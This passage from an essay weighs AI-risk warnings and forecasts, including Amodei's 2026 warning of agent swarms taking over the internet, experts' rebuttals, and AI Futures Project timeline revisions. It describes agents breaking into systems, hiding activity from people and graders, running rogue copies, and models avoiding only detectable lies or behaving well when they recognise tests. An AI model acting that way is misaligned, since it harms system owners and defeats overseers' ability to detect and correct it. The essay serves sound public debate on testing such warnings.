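| Agents try to break into systems during ordinary work | Yes | A few small attempts |
| Agents hide their activity from people as well as from automatic graders | Yes | Little effort in the July attack |
| An agent keeps copies running for months on servers it pays for | Yes | Not seen |
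| A rogue deployment survives a determined search | Yes | Not seen |
| Each new generation of models oversteps less, even when it can't tell that it is being tested | No | No clear trend |
| People who play a rogue AI inside a company keep expecting to be caught, even as models improve | No | True of one exercise at Anthropic |
| Agents with wide permissions work for years and cause only minor trouble | No | Too early to say |

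Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as models improve, whether or not their motives do, because a more capable model is better at predicting what will get caught. A company that penalizes lying may teach its model to avoid only the lies that people would detect. So the fifth observation counts for much less if the models can recognize a test. The same problem arises with employees who know when an auditor is coming, so raising it is not a trick to protect the warning. But people who give the warning should therefore say which kinds of good behaviour would reassure them. If no kind would, Barnett and his co-authors are right about them.

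### Amodei's six to twelve months

A date makes a warning easier to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei imagined a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months, such agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That puts the deadline between March and September 2027.

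Several security experts thought this unrealistic. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Axios that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, even for AI agents, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies (Sabin 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, complained that anybody can invent endless science-fiction plots if they "don't have to show" how the idea becomes reality. Notch's demand for a route is reasonable here because Amodei was extending a known incident by a year at most, not describing a superintelligence whose plans nobody could follow. Amodei could have said which obstacles he expects AI agents to overcome.

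Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet runs almost free on other people's devices, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. A company can cut the agents off if they use its model, and somebody has to pay for the hardware if they use a public one. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The difference is real, and the hardware objection to escape rests on the same fact. But OpenAI had this control in July, when the agents ran on its computers and at its expense, and it still took days to pull them back.

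Others thought the danger was closer. Rahul Madduluri, who co-founded the security company Doppel, told Axios that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows.

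The two groups are partly answering different questions. Amodei's sentence combines a claim about controlling the entire internet, which Dhamani has good reason to doubt, with a claim about damage, which might require controlling only a small part of it. Dhamani said it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally. Answering that would require specifying how many machines the swarm must hold, for how long, and against how much resistance.

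Even with a definition, waiting until September 2027 is a poor test, because Amodei said only what a swarm could do, and the capability might exist without being used. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the capability exists throughout a given year, and a 10% chance that, if it does, some swarm uses it. A year without an attack should then lower the probability that the capability exists from 50% to only about 47%. A more direct and better test would be for outside evaluators to release the best models in a large isolated network with realistic defences and see how much of it they controlled after a month. Amodei proposes giving such evaluators permanent access to AI companies, which would put them in a good position to try this. If the best models of September 2027 did badly, he would have been wrong about the date.

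A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed within hours that companies need to pace their progress and promised to admit outside evaluators too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the size of the risk depends on people's choices. He is surely right, but this lets any forecaster whose prediction fails claim that people prevented the harm by acting on the warning. If nothing goes wrong by next September, people may argue for years about whether the warning was mistaken or helped prevent a disaster.

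### A forecast that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has made more exact forecasts, but of capabilities rather than takeovers. One milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if those humans were the best in the world. Another is AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which could automate all white-collar work.

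| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the likeliest single year for human-level AI |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the old model did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo moves his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
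| November 2026 | All the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explained that the group's first revision made its forecast less alarming because its members had become less confident that AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. The next revisions made the forecast more alarming (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026; Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group would not have needed to revise a theory that was compatible with any evidence.

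The November revision followed a failed prediction. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. They published the failed prediction and began looking for the cause.

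Before METR's measurement, Anthropic had set its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

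The forecasts for 2027 are less certain than the headline suggests. Lifland and his co-authors got a date between July and September 2027 when they extended the recent trend in AI's judgement about research, and mid-2028 when they extended the trend in how much AI speeds up staff. Their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave February 2027. They rely heavily on that estimate, which concerns one company and has a wide range. If the true figure is 1.3, the case for moving the dates is much weaker.

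The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Whether one arrives that year will hardly settle who was right. If the people he disagrees with put the chance at 55% and he puts it at 45%, its arrival would favour their forecast by a ratio of only 55 to 45. It takes many predictions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, so the smaller milestones along the way are worth recording.

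Faster progress would also confirm only half of the warning, because a Superhuman AI Researcher might do what its overseers want. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within 6–12 months. This claim is much stronger than any about research speed, and harder to check. Mowshowitz points out that people may lose the ability to change the outcome well before AI is visibly in charge. In *AI 2027* the gap is about two and a half years. If that is realistic, the absence of a visible takeover in 2027 would not prove Christiano wrong.

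The group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, so a slowdown could become another excuse if the forecasts turn out wrong. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated in advance how much delay various measures would cause. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Continuing this would delay the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, imposed from January 2027, would delay it by about two months, and delaying one large training run by six weeks would delay it by only two or three days. So if no such AI has appeared by the end of 2028, and companies have done nothing more than this to slow down, the forecasters will not be able to blame the slowdown.
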